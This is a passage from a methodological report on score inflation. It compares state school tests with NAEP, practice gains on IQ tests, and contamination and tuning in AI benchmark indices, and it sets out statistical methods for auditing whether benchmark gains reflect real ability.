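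Unlike reallocation, coaching of this kind exaggerates what pupils know about the tested topic. A little coaching can still make scores more accurate, for example when young children have never filled in a machine-readable answer sheet. But teaching pupils to eliminate wrong options on multiple-choice questions doesn't help them solve real problems that come without options.

Both reallocation and coaching depend on a predictable test. Texas released its questions each year, and the next year's questions were new but very similar in format and content. A 2008 account in Education Week describes teachers and administrators working out which concepts come up regularly and adjusting their lessons to match. If each year's test instead drew its topics at random in proportion to their share of the subject, *tᵢ* would equal *dᵢ* on average and dropping statistics would bring no gain. Similarly,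 if most triangles had sides that weren't whole numbers, memorising triples would hardly help.

### What an inflated trend can still reveal

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) is the newest large comparison of state tests with NAEP. Ho here is Andrew Ho of Harvard, not the Ho whose method underlies the Epoch index. The title refers to a saying that a person with two watches is never quite sure what time it is.

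The study covers reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8, in all 50 states and Washington, DC, from 2009 to 2024. It compares two-year changes on the state test and on NAEP wherever a state kept its test comparable and had usable data, which gives 628 pairs. The main analysis leaves out 2019 to 2022 because of the pandemic. On average, state scores rose 0.045 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years, and 0.049 more since 2015. Two older studies, of fewer states in the 1990s and 2000s, found about 0.08.

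A gap of 0.05 every two years would add up to 0.25 over a decade, about the same as the effect of small classes on third-grade reading in a Tennessee study that Klein and colleagues cite. But states change their tests too often for many trends to last that long. For example, only 17% of state tests stayed comparable from 2013 to 2015. The researchers treat the 0.05 as descriptive and don't claim it is all inflation, because pupils may have made real progress on material that only the state tests cover.

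States where scores rose more on the state test also tended to improve more on NAEP, but the study gives very different figures for how closely the two trends agree. The correlation between the true trends is

*r = covariance / √(variance of NAEP trends × variance of state-test trends)*

This is 0.00168 / √(0.00101 × 0.00746), or 0.61, for the years since 2015, and 0.47 for the whole period. Both figures assume the state tests are free from two kinds of error that are hard to measure.

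Linking error arises when a state uses common items to put two years' tests on one scale. If those items happen to be unusually easy for this year's pupils, the whole state's average shifts, and testing more pupils doesn't help. Discretisation error arises because states report how many pupils fall into each of a few achievement levels, and coarse test scores make these counts imprecise. The more of the state tests' variance is error, the smaller the true variance in the formula and the higher the correlation:

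| Assumed variance from these errors | Reliability of state trends | Correlation with NAEP trends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 0.002 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0.004 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

An earlier study of a state test suggests an error of about 0.002 to 0.004 over two years, so 0.61 is probably too low. But that range comes from a single test, and states don't publish the figures needed to settle the question.

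NAEP trends have a different weakness. Since 2015 their reliability has been only 0.38, which means that most of the variation in two-year changes between states is noise from testing a sample of pupils. This makes it possible for a biased state test to help estimate true progress on NAEP. The method is to shrink the state's result towards the average:

*estimated NAEP change = average NAEP change + 0.22 × (state-test change − average state-test change)*

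Suppose a state reports a gain of 0.141 on its own test. Since 2015, the average change was 0.041 on state tests and −0.008 on NAEP, so the estimate is −0.008 + 0.22 × (0.141 − 0.041) = 0.014, about a tenth of the reported gain. The next table gives the typical error (root mean squared error, in standard deviations) of several estimates for the years since 2015.

| Estimate of the true NAEP change | Typical error |
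|---|---|
| Reported state-test change | 0.087 |
| Reported state-test change minus the average bias | 0.072 |
| Reported NAEP change | 0.046 |
| Shrunken estimate from the state test alone | 0.025 |
| Shrunken estimate from both tests | 0.022 |

The shrunken estimate is nearly twice as accurate as NAEP's own reported change, even though the state test has a known bias, but most of this accuracy comes from the shrinkage. The true NAEP changes differ so little between states that guessing the average change for every state would have a typical error of only √0.00101, or 0.032. The state test reduces this to 0.025, a useful but modest improvement. Calculating the average and the factor of 0.22 requires past NAEP results. With these, the state test can fill in for NAEP in a year when NAEP isn't given, as long as the relationship between the two tests stays about the same.

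### Objections to the audit comparison

One objection is that the two tests measure different things. Carey, a commentator discussed in Education Week, regards the gap as merely a mismatch between state and national standards. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, compared individual items on TAAS and NAEP and found some evidence for this. Differences in the skills and formats tested explained the extra TAAS gains in fourth grade, but not those in eighth grade.

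Even in fourth grade, whether the extra gains count as inflation depends on how people interpret the scores. The gains may be real if TAAS is supposed to measure the skills that Texas chose to test, but gains limited to particular skills and formats are inflated if parents read the score as a measure of mathematics in general. Koretz similarly argues in Education Week (2008) that scores on even a "right on target" test become inflated if teachers neglect other material that matters for the conclusions people draw. The objection that gains may be real on the skills a test was meant to measure applies less to the 1991 study than to the NAEP comparisons, because the study's audit test had been the district's official test four years earlier.

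Motivation is another concern. Pupils have little reason to try hard on NAEP, but Klein and colleagues argue that this low effort should stay fairly constant, which would lower scores without affecting the trend. Falling effort could explain a gap of 0.3 standard deviations in four years only if it reduced NAEP scores by that much over the same period, which seems unlikely. Rising effort on the state test is a more plausible problem. When a test first begins to count, pupils who used to guess may start to try, which raises the average although nobody has learned anything. This increase fits the definition of score inflation, but it is not caused by teaching to the test and should stop after a few years.

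The testing researcher Richard Phelps disputes the explanation for score inflation more than its existence. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, he complains that the evidence against high-stakes testing is thin and relies heavily on the 1991 study, which named neither the district nor the tests. The criticism is fair, because outsiders can't check that study. However, there was a reason for the secrecy, as another district had withdrawn weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.

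Phelps thinks lax security is a better explanation. He notes in *Teaching to the test* that Cannell mainly blamed dishonest educators and poor security, and that a court decision had ruled out basing high-stakes decisions about pupils on the kind of tests Cannell compared. If scores were inflated on tests without such stakes, stakes for pupils can't be the whole cause, although schools still had reasons to want good results. Nonpartisan Education Review's *Dismissive Reviews in Education Policy Research* also objects that later studies don't control for how schools administered the tests. This objection applies to Texas, where teachers gave TAAS to their own pupils while trained outsiders gave NAEP.

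The comparison with NAEP can't separate cheating from coaching, and both may have contributed. The parallel form in the 1991 study is some evidence against lax security there, but only for about 135 pupils. Whatever the cause, the state score overstates how much pupils have learned. The cause matters for deciding what to do, because better security would stop teachers from passing on answers but not from dropping statistics from their lessons.

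Phelps also considers low-stakes tests an unreliable basis for comparison. *Two Watches* partly supports him, because NAEP trends are noisy. But random noise would make NAEP trends too high about as often as too low, so it can't explain an average gap in one direction across 628 comparisons.

### What carries over to AI models

The same comparison works for AI models. An evaluator can measure the gain from one model to the next on an index's benchmarks and on an audit test of the same abilities. A correlation between the two tests at one date can miss score inflation, because it stays the same if tuning adds 10 points to every current model's index score. Partly for this reason, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, consider traditional validation inadequate for gains.

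The kinds of test preparation also have close counterparts in AI benchmarking. Training on leaked items is like learning the employer's 40 words, and practising a benchmark's answer format is like coaching. Choosing training text that resembles particular benchmarks is like reallocation, and in the experiment with ten core benchmarks it also worsened results on other benchmarks.

Like a parallel form of a school test, an audit that uses fresh items in a benchmark's usual style may catch memorised answers but miss tuning to that style. An audit that also changes the format can catch both, but some of the drop in scores may then come from the new format being harder.

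AI evaluators have a large advantage over education researchers because they can run an old model on a new audit test if they still have it. Education researchers can't go back and give a new test to the third-graders of 1986. Evaluators can also give the same model both tests, so differences in scores can't come from changes in who attends the school or sits the exam. Low motivation is not a problem in the same form, but evaluators need to use the same effort settings and tools on both tests because a model with less time to reason may score lower.

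A state's average comes from thousands of pupils whose good and bad days cancel out, but a model is a single test-taker, and the precision of its score depends mostly on the number of items. If a model would solve 60% of all similar problems, its score on a 200-item audit has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Five points of inflation would therefore be hard to detect for one model, even if the average inflation across 50 models were clear.

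Models can also memorise far more than pupils can. Few children could learn the answers to 5,000 competition problems, but Schaeffer and colleagues' small models did so once their training data contained enough copies. Leaked items therefore threaten an AI benchmark much more than a school test of the same length.

NAEP has remained a useful audit test for decades partly because it does not score individual schools. An AI audit that publishes a result for each model gives every developer a reason to prepare for it, and its scores may then become inflated like those of the benchmarks it was supposed to check. NAEP also has a content framework that a national panel agreed on, whereas there is no agreement on what general ability in an AI model includes. A developer whose model gains on an index but not on the audit can therefore more easily object that the audit measures something else.

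## Practice gains on intelligence tests and the general factor in benchmark scores

An IQ is also a composite index. It combines a person's results on several tests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and shape puzzles, into one number that people read as general intelligence. People score higher when they retake these tests, and psychologists have long argued about whether the extra points reflect greater intelligence or only familiarity with the tests. Much of that argument is about what correlations among tests can prove, and supporters of AI indices rely on similar correlations.

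### How much practice raises scores

Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007), in *Retesting in selection*, combined 50 studies of 134,436 people and found that scores on cognitive ability tests rise by an average of 0.26 standard deviations with practice. That is about 4 points on the usual IQ scale, which has a standard deviation of 15. The gains were larger when people were also coached and when they retook the identical test.

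Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, review several such meta-analyses. The average gain is 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations on an identical form and 0.22 to 0.23 on an alternate form with different items. Some of the difference probably comes from remembered answers. But when the new items differ from the old ones only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as on an identical form, so people must have learned how to solve that type of item. An alternate form of this kind therefore fails to detect most of the practice effect, just as the parallel form in the 1991 school study failed to detect the score inflation.

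Deliberate preparation has similar effects. Practising on sample items raises scores by 0.22 to 0.40 standard deviations, and coaching by an instructor raises them by 0.33 to 0.64. Explaining how the test works adds almost nothing. More able people gain more from retesting, so practice tends to widen the gaps between people's scores.

### Loadings, intercepts and invariance

To ask whether general ability has risen, psychologists use the reflective model from the start of this report, with one extra term. The expected score on test *j* is

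*τⱼ + λⱼ · g*

where *g* is the general factor, the loading *λⱼ* is the number of points that one unit of *g* adds, and the intercept *τⱼ* is the expected score of someone whose *g* is zero (the average, on the usual scale). If *g* changes by Δ*g* and the intercept by Δ*τⱼ*, while the loading stays the same, the average gain on the test is

*λⱼ · Δg + Δτⱼ*

In this invented example, two groups gain the same total on three tests for different reasons.

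| Test | Loading | Gain if *g* rises by 0.5 | Gain from practice on spatial puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Vocabulary | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Spatial puzzles | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | | 11 | 11 |

A single change in *g* explains all three gains in the first group but not the results in the second, where the reasoning gain implies that *g* rose by 0.2, the spatial gain implies that it rose by 2.25, and the vocabulary result implies no change. The intercepts must have shifted, so a person with the same *g* now has a different expected score. This violates measurement invariance, the condition that equal ability gives equal expected scores on every occasion or in every group.

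Researchers usually test invariance in steps. They first check that the same tests depend on the same factor on both occasions, then that the loadings are equal (weak invariance), and then that the intercepts are equal (strong invariance). Average ability can be compared over time only if both the loadings and the intercepts are equal. Correlations among the tests can't show whether the intercepts are equal, because they don't change when everyone's score on a test rises by the same amount.

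Passing every step still doesn't prove that ability rose. If practice happened to add 5, 4 and 2 points, the gains would look exactly like a rise in *g*.

### Whether practice raises general ability

Studies of practice disagree, partly because they use different methods. In *Practice and Coaching on IQ Tests* (2001), te Nijenhuis, Voskuijl and Schijve found that tests with high loadings on *g* were harder to prepare for in their coaching data, but not in their practice data. They also found evidence that both practice and coaching make a set of tests depend less on *g*. In *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007), a meta-analysis of 64 retest studies, te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier found a perfect negative correlation between tests' *g* loadings and their score gains. They concluded that the gains were specific to the tests and unrelated to *g*.

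That conclusion is stronger than the correlation supports. Suppose three tests with *g* loadings of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 show gains of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28 standard deviations. The correlation between loadings and gains is −1, although the gains are almost equal. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations in *g* would produce gains of 0.15, 0.21 and 0.27, which is nearly the whole gain on the third test. The correlation reflects only the pattern of gains across tests, so it can't show how much of their size comes from *g*. It also depends on which tests are in the battery.

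Estrada, Ferrer and colleagues (2015) therefore tested invariance directly in *A general factor of intelligence fails to account for changes*. They gave 477 psychology students four intelligence tests twice, four weeks apart. In between, one group practised memory tasks, another practised speed tasks and a third did no practice. All three groups improved by about the same amount, so the practice sessions made no measurable difference.

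The intercepts changed while the loadings stayed equal. The model fitted much worse when Estrada and colleagues required one change in *g* to explain all the gains. The first two columns of figures below come from their fitted model, which sets the loading of the spatial test to 1. If *g* explained all the gains, the four figures in the last column would be equal.

| Test | Loading | Gain (points) | Gain divided by loading |
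|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 0.61 | 1.41 | 2.3 |
| Abstract reasoning | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.58 | 1.58 | 2.7 |
| Spatial relations | 1.00 | 2.93 | 2.9 |

Three of the tests roughly agree, and most of the misfit seems to come from abstract reasoning. All the students took the odd-numbered items first and the even-numbered ones second. If the even-numbered abstract reasoning items were harder, that could have hidden a gain on that test. The result is therefore less decisive than the paper's title suggests. The table also shows how fragile correlations between gains and loadings are, since the correlation rises from 0.17 to 0.99 when abstract reasoning is left out.

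Practice hardly changed how the students compared with each other. Their estimated *g* before and after practice correlated at 0.975 or higher in every group. Reeve and Lam (2005), whom Estrada and colleagues cite, described a "psychometric paradox" in which scores changed but measurement invariance held and ability estimates stayed stable. Robison and colleagues also found the same measurement structure both times when they gave 255 young adults 24 cognitive measures twice, two weeks apart.

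### How invariance and score gains can coexist

Much of the paradox disappears once we specify which ability is held equal. A person's *g* affects narrower abilities, such as solving matrix puzzles, which in turn affect the answers to individual items. Suppose practice improves only the narrow ability. A practised person then has the same chance of solving each puzzle as an unpractised person with the same matrix skill, so the items pass an invariance test for that skill. But the practised person has a higher matrix score than an unpractised person with the same *g*, so the test fails as a measure of *g*.

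Sommer and Arendasy favour an explanation of this kind, in which people try several ways of solving a type of item and learn which ones work. Easy items leave them more spare attention for this, which would explain why able people, who find more of the items easy, gain more. In the studies they review, neither retesting nor preparation makes items function differently, and the gains don't carry over to broader abilities. By contrast, when test-takers share leaked items, those items become easier and less discriminating, and the test may start to measure long-term memory. An invariance test on single items is therefore more likely to expose leaks than practice.

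Longer practice may have broader effects than a retest. Estrada and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which 204 adults practised 12 tasks and improved in the underlying abilities as well as on the tests. They also suggest that real-life performance may be the ultimate criterion, but note that evidence on it is scarce.

The same dispute arises over the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ of about 3 points a decade during the twentieth century. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores of 1,187 children from in and around Louisville, Kentucky, between 1957 and 1999. Scores on picture and puzzle tests rose more than the tests' loadings on *g* predicted, and scores on verbal tests rose less. Some researchers call such gains "hollow", while others reply that uneven gains are to be expected because better conditions let people specialise. Giangrande and colleagues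 also caution that changes in the correlations among tests do not map directly onto changes in average *g*, and the same holds for AI benchmarks.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The accompanying method description, however, refers to 15 benchmarks and reverses the two category figures. Epoch AI cites this agreement between benchmarks as the motivation for an index with a single capability factor.

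Factor analyses of language models give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reported a share of almost 70% in another data set, though up to three factors were distinguishable from random noise. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks, but only 19 models had complete data.

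These percentages add less to the correlations than they seem to. If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

*[1 + (k − 1)r] / k*

If 17 tests all correlate with one another at 0.73, the first factor accounts for 75% of the variance. A large first factor is therefore mostly another way of reporting that benchmarks correlate highly. Factor analysis is more informative about the variation that remains after the first factor.

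A general factor usually leaves some of the variation in benchmark scores unexplained. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor on the Hugging Face leaderboard, but two knowledge-heavy benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, shared variance that it did not explain. The factor scores had a reliability of 0.789, which implies a standard error of nearly half a standard deviation (√0.211 = 0.46). They are precise enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not neighbours in a ranking. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

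An index will also look more like a measure of one ability if it leaves out safety benchmarks. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, found two separate abilities, general reasoning and safety, in the results of 100 open-weight models.

### What the general factor might be

The general factor in benchmark scores could largely reflect model size. According to Kearns, earlier factor models ignored size, and their dominant factor appears to be a proxy for it. Kearns removed this factor by modelling the effect of size separately. Hardy and colleagues also found that their general factor rose steeply and consistently with the number of parameters.

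The factor's link with model size doesn't make it spurious, because larger models may well be more able, just as older children know more than younger ones. But the link does weaken the comparison with human intelligence. Among children aged four to 16, scores on vocabulary and long-jump tests would correlate strongly because both improve with age, even though the tests measure different abilities. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlation might be close to zero.

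Hardy and colleagues' results also show a pattern that resembles a practice effect. Models with instruction tuning, which trains them to follow a user's requests, scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, and 0.22 units lower on the general factor. The data are observational, since people uploaded these models for their own reasons, but the pattern is what one would expect if instruction tuning improved a narrow skill and left general ability roughly unchanged.

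### Why high correlations are weak evidence of validity

High correlations between benchmarks written by different people for different subjects are some evidence that the benchmarks measure a common ability. If scores were mostly noise, or if each reflected a separate skill, the correlations would be low. But the size of a correlation depends heavily on which models are in the sample.

Suppose two benchmarks each measure general ability plus something specific, and the specific parts are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 100. The correlation between the benchmarks is then the variance they share divided by the total variance.

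| Sample of models | Variance of ability | Variance of shared tuning | Variance of specific part | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released over several years | 400 | 0 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Released in one year | 25 | 0 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Released in one year, unequally tuned | 25 | 75 | 100 | 0.50 |

All three rows use the same benchmarks. In the first row, the models differ so much in overall strength that almost any two tests would rank them similarly. In the second, the models are closer in overall strength, so the parts of their scores specific to each benchmark matter more. The third adds tuning that raises both of a model's scores equally, but by different amounts for different models. This tuning raises the correlation from 0.20 to 0.50, although the benchmarks measure ability no better than before.

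Epoch AI acknowledges the first problem. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models, which is far too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The index correlates with its component benchmarks at a median of 0.90, but it is calculated from them, so this correlation is not independent support.

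Shared tuning is harder to rule out, because high correlations are some evidence against inflation on single benchmarks but none against a developer preparing models for every benchmark in the index. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier gives the best reason to doubt that tuning creates most of the general factor. Benchmarks agreed more closely after all models had the same preparation, which should have reduced the agreement if unequal tuning had produced most of it. But that experiment used models that outsiders could train, and the leading commercial models may differ.

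The correlations would be more persuasive if they also held among models of similar size and release date. Discriminant evidence would also help, such as a low correlation between the index and how much effort developers put into preparing for benchmarks, but nobody outside the companies has a good measure of that effort.

### Testing invariance across developers and release periods

The Epoch index assumes invariance, because it gives each benchmark one difficulty and one slope for all models. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, objects that nobody can take invariance for granted when developers tune their models to different degrees on different data. Two models with the same MMLU score may have very different strengths if only one developer trained on legal questions.

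*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) comes closest to a test across developers. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of solving an item. Zheng and Yang took the stored answers of thousands of open models and sorted the models by name into the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They estimated how much each item favoured some families after adjusting for ability, kept the half of the items with the smallest family effects, and scored other models on those. As a control, they scored the same models on random sets of the same number of items, matched for topic and difficulty.

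The table shows the share of model pairs that changed order. Each pair consists of two models from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Items with small family effects | Random items (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
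| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the order of nearly tied models depended on which items were included, much more than chance would explain. The overall rankings barely moved, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changing order, and no family gained consistently across the benchmarks. These results support the reliability of large gaps between models but cast doubt on one-point gaps, which are common at the top of leaderboards.

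An item may favour Qwen models because they saw it in training or because they are better at that kind of problem. The method can't separate the two, so the result doesn't show that the families differ in contamination. Many models in a family were modified by people outside the original developer, so a family is only a rough stand-in for a developer. Zheng and Yang adjusted for between eight and 128 dimensions of ability, whereas an index uses one, so their test is more lenient than a test of whether models with the same index value have equal expected scores.

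For release periods, the closest result is Zhu's finding that six of nine anchor benchmarks gave different scores to models of equal estimated ability from different years. Zheng and Yang also cite a Stanford course project by Xu (2026) on whether item parameters stay stable across model generations, but by their account it adjusts only partly for ability and has no held-out validation. Other studies compare languages (*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, 2026) or people with chatbots (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*). Nobody appears to have published a full invariance test of the Epoch or Artificial Analysis index across leading developers or release periods.

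Such a test would need results for every group on the same benchmarks, preferably item by item. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) points out that a gain of 2 percentage points between versions can come from a small improvement on every item or from very different patterns, such as gains on some items and losses on others. The groups would also have to overlap in ability. If every model from 2023 scores below 30% on a benchmark and every model from 2026 scores above 90%, there are no models of equal ability to compare.

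The small number of models is another obstacle. Suppose the benchmark scores of equally able models have a standard deviation of 10 points. With ten independent models in each group, the difference between the group means has a standard error of 10 × √(2/10), or 4.5 points, even if the researchers know every model's ability exactly. With 100 in each group, the standard error is 1.4 points. Few leading developers have released 100 models, and successive versions of one model are not independent. Open models are plentiful, which is probably why researchers have studied them first.

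In an online discussion of the Epoch index with the forum writer Gregory, a reader proposed letting each benchmark's slope differ between models released before and after the benchmark. This is a sensible start, but leaks can also make a benchmark easier without changing its slope, so its difficulty should be allowed to differ too.

If *g* and every benchmark's intercept can all change, the average gains aren't enough to estimate each change. Ten benchmarks give ten observed gains, but there are 11 unknowns, the ten changes in intercept and the change in *g*. Researchers therefore have to assume that at least one benchmark's intercept stayed the same. If they choose one that developers tuned for, they will count its inflation as a gain in ability and misestimate the intercept changes for the other nine.

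## How to test an index for inflation

To separate inflation from real gains, evaluators need at least one test that has stayed equally hard for every model compared. A fresh test is a good candidate because developers can't have prepared for it. Evaluators can write new items that match the old ones, use material that appeared after the models' training ended, alter existing items, or mix new items into the regular test.

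### Matched fresh tests

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a new set of word problems that people wrote in the same style. The researchers checked that the two sets were similar in features such as human solve rate and number of solution steps. Several families of models did consistently worse on the new problems, but many of the strongest models did about equally well on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation caused part of the difference.

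The design assumes that the new items are as hard as the old ones. A slightly harder set would lower every model's score, so an average drop is weak evidence of inflation by itself. Differences between models are better evidence. If two models score 80% on the old items and only one falls to 72% on the new ones, greater difficulty can't easily explain the difference.

GSM1k also copies GSM8K's style, so it has the same weakness as the parallel form in the 1991 school study. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, at equal computing power, newer models did better than older ones on GSM8K mostly because they had practised this kind of problem. Such practice would raise scores on GSM1k too, and anyone comparing the two benchmarks would mistake the extra points for real ability.

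*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) uses other models as a reference to correct for differences in difficulty between a benchmark and a fresh counterpart. Suppose that models with 80% on the benchmark usually score 74% on the counterpart. A model that scores 80% on the benchmark but 65% on the counterpart then has an estimated inflation of nine points rather than the full 15-point gap. This works only if the reference models' scores are sound, because inflation that all of them share would look like a difference in difficulty.

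Without a reference of this kind, even a large gap is weak evidence of inflation. In a blog post, Pan (2026) contrasts GPT-4's 88% on MMLU with GPT-4o's 73.4% on MMLU-CF, a version meant to be free of contamination. But the two scores come from different models and different questions, and harder questions could account for much of the 14.6-point gap.

### Text that is newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a text that didn't exist when its training ended. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) therefore tested 80 base models on 7,000 text samples collected in July 2026. The samples came from 14 categories, including news, fiction, scientific papers and computer code.

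The models had no questions to answer. Tan and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the next token, and expressed the result as the size to which the model could compress the text. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 costs three. The compression rate is

*CR = 100 × (total bits) / (8 × bytes in the original text)*

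so a lower rate means better prediction. An uncompressed text of 1,000 bytes takes up 8,000 bits. Google's Gemma-4-31B had the lowest overall rate, 6.00%, at which such a text would need only 480 bits.

Models that compressed technical text better also scored higher on MMLU, with a rank correlation of −0.88. But the correlation could be high even if many of the MMLU scores were inflated, because the models ranged from under one billion to over 30 billion parameters, and size alone accounted for 91.5% of the variation in overall compression. A better audit would compare models of similar size and look for any whose MMLU score is higher than their compression predicts.

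Comparing two models of similar size is informative even without MMLU. The table gives compression rates (lower is better) for Meta's Llama 2-7B, released in 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, released in 2024.

| Text from July 2026 | Llama 2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| English fiction | 10.18 | 10.34 |
| News | 8.23 | 8.56 |
| English encyclopedia articles | 8.03 | 8.33 |
| Mathematics papers | 7.47 | 6.37 |
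| Python code | 5.96 | 4.96 |

The newer model is much better at predicting mathematics and code, and slightly worse at everything else in the table. Leaked items can't explain the improvement, so it is probably real. But an index made up mostly of mathematics and code would overstate how much the model had improved in general, much as a state test overstates progress when teachers stop teaching statistics.

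The method assumes that the text is new. Tan and colleagues warn that publication dates and training cutoffs may be incomplete, and that a model may have seen an earlier copy. The collection also becomes less reliable over time, because later models can train on it. The most serious limit for auditing an index is that compression suits only base models, whereas the leading indices rank finished models that follow instructions and use tools.

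### Looking for a drop at the training cutoff

Test items with known dates can be used to check finished models for leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) used LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 programming-contest problems with known release dates, to compare scores on problems from before and after several models' training cutoffs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each showed a significant drop at their own cutoff and none at the other models' cutoffs (*p* = 0.023 and 0.017). If contest problems had simply become harder, scores should have dropped at the other cutoffs too. The paper cautions that detecting leakage doesn't measure how much it inflates scores.

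*InteractBench* (2026) applied a similar check to six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It recalculated each model's score on programming problems from a given year onwards, moved the starting year forward, and found no sudden fall. This is only mildly reassuring, because there would also be no sudden fall if problems from every year had leaked, or if tuning had helped with old and new problems alike.

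How evaluators write the questions also affects whether a drop appears. *Test of Time* (2026) reports that when a language model made simple changes to the items in benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench, the drop disappeared for the same models. An evaluator who generates questions from recent documents and finds no drop therefore can't conclude that the models' older scores are free of contamination.

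### Does inflation change the ranking?

Tan and colleagues remark that "inflated scores need not reorder leaderboards", which would reassure anyone who uses an index only for its ranking. The same sentence cites two works. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) measured overlap between test items and training text for 13 benchmarks and seven models from two families. It found that contamination may have a much larger effect than developers had reported, and that the effect differs with model size. This supports the first half of the sentence, that overlap doesn't affect every model equally, but unequal effects can change a ranking. The support for the second half comes from Xiao and Cheng (2026), *Contamination inflates scores but rarely reorders large language model leaderboards*.

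Zhu's result fits that title, since removing six suspect benchmarks hardly changed the order of 496 models. *LLMEval-Fair* (2026), which followed nearly 60 models for 30 months, also reports very stable rankings. However, its rankings come from a private question bank, and they could be stable and still disagree with public ones.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked models on 208 questions about events and on 94 questions whose answers became known after the models' training. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.53. Models were 5 points (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 26 points (Claude Sonnet) more accurate on events from before their training cutoff.

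The reordering probably has causes besides contamination. The clean set included 46 questions that weren't among the original 208. A score on 94 questions also has a standard error of about five points, enough to change the order of models with similar ability. Knowing about past events and forecasting future ones are also different skills, so the best model at each may differ. Still, the ranking is unlikely to be right when some models can remember the answers and others have to predict them.

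Inflation tends to leave a ranking unchanged when it is similar across models or small compared with the gaps between their scores. Neither condition is safe to assume for the models at the top of an index.

### Altering the items

Altering existing items takes less work than writing new ones. Usually, the evaluator changes the wording or the numbers and checks whether the score falls, as it did for the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on copies of a test. Song and colleagues instead looked for scores that rise when the questions are made worse.

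In Song and colleagues' experiment, the model that answers never sees the original question. One or more copies of the same model, called routers, read the question and pass on their own versions. In the clean condition, a single router passes on everything as completely as possible. In the noisy condition, one to nine routers each delete some useful information, rewrite the rest and add irrelevant material. The answering model receives all their versions together and chooses an option. Song and colleagues argue that noise shouldn't systematically help on an uncontaminated benchmark. If it does, they think the fragments have probably reactivated the model's memory of the item or of similar text.

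They tested 12 models on the same 100 multiple-choice questions, which makes 1,200 answers in each condition.

| Noisy routers | Models above their clean score | Answers that became right | Answers that became wrong | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 112 | 150 | −3.2 |
| 5 | 7 | 137 | 135 | +0.2 |
| 8 | 10 | 150 | 110 | +3.3 |
| 9 | 8 | 180 | 116 | +5.3 |

Higher scores under noise don't establish contamination here, because the clear gains appear when eight or nine noisy versions of a question are compared with one clean version. With one router on each side, noise lowered the average score. A detail that one router deletes may survive in another's version, and reading several wordings may help a model understand the question. Both advantages would also exist for questions the model had never seen. Comparing nine noisy routers with nine clean ones would isolate the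 effect of noise. Isolating contamination would also require repeating the experiment on fresh questions, which the model can't have memorised.

Some of the scores look like technical failures. Qwen3.5-122B got exactly 0% in five of the nine noisy settings and then 54% with eight routers. Random guessing among four options would almost never get all 100 questions wrong. Qwen3.5-35B had three zeros, and its clean score was only 16%, so its later rise to 42% may mostly reflect a faulty baseline. The general pattern holds without these two models. The other ten lose a net 20 correct answers with one noisy router and gain between 21 and 41 with five or more. Extra routers seem to help, but the experiment can't show whether memory plays any part.

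Song and colleagues also count any rise as a violation, even one more correct answer out of 100. Seed-1.6-Flash has four violations, each a rise from 71 correct answers to 72.

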